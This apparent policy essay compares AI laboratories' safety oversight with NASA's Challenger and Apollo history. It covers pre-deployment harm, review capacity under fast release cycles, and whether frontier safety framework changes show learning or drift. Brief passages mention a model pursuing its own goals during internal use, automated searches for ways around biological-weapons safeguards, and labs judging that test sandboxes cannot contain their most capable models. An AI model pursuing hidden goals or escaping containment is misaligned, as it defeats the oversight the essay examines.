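Barkett and colleagues argue that there is more reason for concern with AI because it has nothing like an O-ring to measure, and people can't correct what they can't see. They may be right, but this argument also makes their theory hard to disprove, because both clear warnings and a lack of warnings would support it.

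An AI laboratory has a large advantage over NASA because it can copy a model, run the same test a thousand times and record every word. NASA could not fly Challenger again at 31°F to see how often the joint failed. Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea that AI is too strange for ordinary safety engineering. They mention shuttle mission STS-124, on which a crack made one electronic component act as another and the control units read the same sensors differently, yet engineers did not conclude that the shuttle was a new kind of machine.

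On balance, the precedent is less useful for diagnosing problems in AI oversight, because normalization of deviance requires a standard to depart from, and nobody has yet agreed on one for many of the odd results AI models produce.

### Harm before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing a model just before release suits products that mainly endanger their users, such as cars and toys. A powerful model can do harm earlier if someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it pursues goals of its own during training or internal use. METR thinks dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology are better comparisons, because society requires precautions long before anyone puts them to use. It adds that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from its customers, but someone can still steal the model as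 long as the company keeps it.

The Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test, supports METR's argument. Spaceflight has a similar precedent in Apollo 1, whose three astronauts died in a fire during a launch-pad test in January 1967. NASA then halted crewed Apollo flights for 20 months. The forum post on Apollo argues that the pause helped NASA reach the Moon, though a single success can't establish that.

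Most writers compare the review before an AI release with the reviews before a shuttle launch or an airliner's approval. That comparison is weaker because an AI model can cause harm before release, but the lesson about sign-offs can still apply if laboratories require a sign-off earlier, before training or before staff start using the model. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal use.

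### Companies that discuss the danger

Barkett and colleagues concede that AI laboratories are far more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing was. They argue that awareness is not enough while the same structures remain in place, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

NASA's history partly supports the view that people can discuss a danger openly and still come to regard it as normal. Its staff discussed O-ring erosion and foam loss openly for years, but as acceptable risks. The leaders of AI laboratories, however, say publicly that development may be moving too fast to be safe, so they have not come to regard the danger as normal. If they carry on because they expect a less careful rival to take the lead, they are making something closer to a knowing trade-off.

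Normalization of deviance is a weaker explanation for AI laboratories because their executives already recognise the danger, but that recognition doesn't make the laboratories any safer. Training staff to recognise gradual drift would do little for these executives, whereas a limit that applied to every laboratory might help.

Open discussion can also become an empty routine. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the team saw the dissent as a formality.

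### When the next model arrives before the review ends

NASA flew nine shuttle missions in its busiest year before the Challenger accident. AI laboratories can release large models faster than that.

Suppose a full review takes 800 reviewer-days and a team supplies 100 a week, so the review takes eight weeks. The laboratory then lets AI do 60% of the work, or 480 reviewer-days. People do the remaining 320 and recheck a fifth of the AI's share, which takes another 96. The total for people is 416 reviewer-days, or just over four weeks.

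| Time between releases | Share completed by people alone | Share of human work completed with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 100%, with 18 weeks to spare | 100% |
| 7 weeks | 88% | 100% |
| 4 weeks | 50% | 96% |

Automation nearly solves the problem at four weeks but leaves a small shortfall. The team could remove it by rechecking a sixth of the AI's work instead of a fifth, which brings the total to exactly 400 days. No outsider would notice, and the team could trim the rechecking again if the next release came slightly sooner. Even rechecking a random fifth of the work has only a 20% chance of catching a single serious mistake.

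The review might also include an eight-week trial with human volunteers, perhaps to see whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work. Doubling the staff would cut the rest of the review to about two weeks but wouldn't shorten the trial. The AI laboratory could start each trial eight weeks before the release and run two at once, but it would then be testing an early checkpoint. Or it could apply one trial's result to several models, which would mean relying on an older model's record to approve a newer one.

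Anthropic has some evidence that automation can replace slow human testing. It says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it has finished building an automated system for finding ways around the safeguards that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Its goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses. The comparison used those outsiders' searches between 20 April and 11 September, nearly 21 weeks. Anthropic need not repeat the comparison for every model, but somebody has to decide when a new model differs enough to require it.

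Anthropic's release dates in 2026 were 9 June, 24 July, 1 September and 22 September, with gaps of about 6.4, 5.6 and 3 weeks. In the example, a single team with AI's help would finish its work within each of the first two gaps but only 72% of it in the third.

The actual releases came from two model lines. Those of June and early September were Fable models, released 12 weeks apart, and the other two were Opus models, released about eight and a half weeks apart. A separate team for each line could complete even the full 800 days of work by hand. Reviews can also overlap, and an updated model may need less testing than a new one. The dates are therefore no evidence that Anthropic cut a review short, but they make it important to know how many people do the reviewing and whether the same people cover both lines. According to the forum post on Apollo, the EU's code of practice recommends at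 least 20 business days for outside evaluators, a week longer than the last gap. The post proposes 60 business days.

### Learning or drift

A laboratory that changes its safety rules may be learning from experience or lowering its standards. Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell which is happening. Rule changes would follow new safety findings if the laboratory is learning. If it is lowering its standards, they would follow rivals' moves, the wording would become more permissive, and provisions about competitors would become entrenched.

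The table applies this test to seven changes, using the reasons the companies gave.

| Change | Direction | Stated reason | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests every six months instead of three (2024) | Looser | Frequent tests had been rushed | Learning |
| OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards if a rival lacks them (April 2025) | Looser | A rival's release could limit what OpenAI's safeguards achieve | Drift |
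| Anthropic drops sophisticated insiders from one security standard (May 2025) | Looser | The dangers did not depend on an employee stealing the model | Unclear |
| Anthropic ends its pledge to pause (February 2026) | Looser | Less careful rivals would carry on | Drift |
| OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Little change | New laws | Neither |
| OpenAI tightens its rules for training and testing (August 2026) | Stricter | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability | Learning |
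| Anthropic postpones training its next model (November 2026) | Stricter | A higher safety standard | Neither |

OpenAI's changes in August are the best evidence of learning, because they followed specific findings and OpenAI made them despite real drawbacks. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers, and that tighter security significantly delayed research. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of models with tools, because it had concluded that isolated test environments alone could not contain its most capable models.

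Organisations whose safety standards drift also tighten their rules after a failure, as NASA did for a few years after Challenger. A fairer test is whether OpenAI keeps the August rules after a long period without an incident. The company also said the changes were not solely a response to the breach, and Pachocki spoke of preparing for similar developments elsewhere, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

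Some changes fit neither category. OpenAI (2026) presented its governance framework as explaining how its practices align with new laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company's delay in November did not follow a safety incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay will last at least six weeks, which is substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The company had recently sold shares to the public, and they had risen 8%, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, so investors did not obviously react badly to the delay.

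The May 2025 change suggests a possibility that the test leaves out. That month, according to the forum post on Apollo, Claude Opus 4 triggered Anthropic's third safety level, which has stricter safeguards. A company may loosen a rule because its own next model is about to fall under it, in which case neither a safety finding nor a rival would explain the timing.

The timing of an AI company's rule change can't by itself show whether competition or a safety finding prompted it. If rivals release important models at random, on average once every four weeks, there is a 63% chance that at least one appeared in the four weeks before any given change. A researcher could therefore find a competitive event before most changes, and often a safety finding too. The stated reasons also come from the companies themselves, which look better citing safety than commercial pressure.

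The seven companies in Zhu's data weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75%) of the 306 existing commitments they changed. OpenAI's April 2025 revision weakened 30 commitments and strengthened two, and Anthropic's February 2026 revision weakened 56 and strengthened four. But Google DeepMind's latest revision strengthened ten and weakened six.

This matches what Barkett and colleagues expect from drift, but the 75% figure has limitations. It leaves out 173 new commitments, and including them lowers the share of changes that weakened something to about 48%. Zhu's coding rules also count a change that both strengthens and weakens a commitment as a weakening, and they give the removal of a useless commitment the same weight as the end of a pledge to pause. Claude models helped with the initial coding and ran the reliability checks, and no one but Zhu coded the changes by hand. Most importantly,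 Zhu recorded the direction of each change but not what prompted it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that a company may change its published rules without changing its practice, or the reverse.

OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, under way since August, should be more informative. If OpenAI is learning, the new monitoring rules should become permanent and the danger thresholds more precise. If its standards are drifting, the clause about rivals should survive or expand, and the August rules should loosen after a few quiet months.
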